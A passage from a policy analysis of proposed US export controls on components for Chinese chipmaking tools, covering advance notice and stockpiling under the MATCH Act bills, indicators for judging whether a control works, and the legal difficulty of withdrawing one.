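For A, giving notice loses 16 months of delay and gains nothing. For C, surprise doesn't help, and giving notice has no drawback except the warning it gives, even if the talks fail. Lasers and wafer holders resemble C because Japanese companies could supply them. A surprise control by the United States alone would make sense mainly for subsystems that only American companies make, such as the ones McGuire mentions without naming.

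Chinese companies will have more notice than the bills provide, because they have been able to read the MATCH Act since April 2026. If it became law in mid-December and the agencies used the full extension, the controls on allied exports could take effect as late as August 2027, 16 months after the bill appeared. Aishengna could easily buy two years' supply of lasers in that time, if a supplier was willing and free to sell them.

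Governments can try to limit stockpiling while they negotiate. BIS can send letters ordering individual American companies to halt shipments, as it did with Hua Hong's suppliers. Allied governments could quietly ask their companies to keep sales to China near the previous year's level. They could also agree on the control in private and announce it on the day it takes effect, though that is difficult when a legislature is involved. Under the April bills, the agencies have to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling only if they want the 90-day extension, so there is no such requirement for the first 150 days, when most of the buying would probably happen.

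### Signs that a control is working

Before the control starts, officials would need to write down their predictions of how long stocks will last, how soon foreign rivals can fill the gap, and when a Chinese version will be ready. They can then compare each prediction with what happens. One existing baseline is Aishengna's reported plan to build 20 scanners in 2027, although a company with a stock of lasers could meet that target and not run short until 2028.

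| After | Evidence | Finding | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Customs data | One uncontrolled country has replaced most of the lost imports | Tightening if that country will join, otherwise withdrawal |
| One year | Licence applications | Most refusals affect solar, display or laboratory buyers | Narrowing |
| Two years | Toolmakers' accounts and delivery times | Stocks of parts have fallen, and Chinese toolmakers deliver much later than foreign ones | Keeping the control as it is |
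| Two years | The same, with customs data | Deliveries are normal, but there is no visible replacement | Tighter enforcement, because stocks or smuggling are larger than expected |
| Two years | Chinese suppliers' prospectuses and repeat orders | A Chinese version for older chips is in volume production | Narrowing to the advanced version |
| Five years | Fabs' purchases | Fabs choose tools with the Chinese part even where they could buy foreign ones | Withdrawal |
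| Five years | Fabs' purchases | Chinese tools with the part are still scarce or unreliable | Keeping the control, and checking for new suppliers |

**Customs data** show backfill first because they arrive within weeks. Many companies ship from third countries, so an analyst would need export data from every country where a supplier has a factory. A customs code created for the controlled part would work better than one that covers all pumps or power supplies. Imports may fall in the first year simply because toolmakers stockpiled the year before.

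A successful control can increase a toolmaker's total **inventory**, because half-finished machines pile up while they wait for one missing part. It is more useful to track raw materials and parts, which should fall, separately from work in progress, which should rise. Late deliveries are persuasive evidence that the control is working only if foreign toolmakers are delivering on time.

**Prices** can show that a part is scarce, but they are a poor measure of how much the controls hurt toolmakers. If resellers in China ask three times the normal price for a generator, uncontrolled suppliers haven't met the demand, but the toolmaker can probably afford to pay. A falling price could mean that a replacement has arrived or that toolmakers have stopped building the machine, and delivery figures for the machine would show which.

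**Qualification news** would justify a change in the rule only if repeat orders from two or three toolmakers followed.

Total sales of Chinese tools and lost sales by American companies don't belong on this list, because both can grow whether or not the control causes any delay.

Withdrawing a control may be the hardest of these decisions to carry out. Under both April bills, agencies would judge whether China can match a component "as of the date of the enactment" of the law. If that wording is read literally, a wafer holder that Chinese firms mastered in 2029 would stay on the list because they couldn't make it in 2026. The original House bill would expire after five years, but under the Senate version, removing the wafer holder could take another act of Congress.
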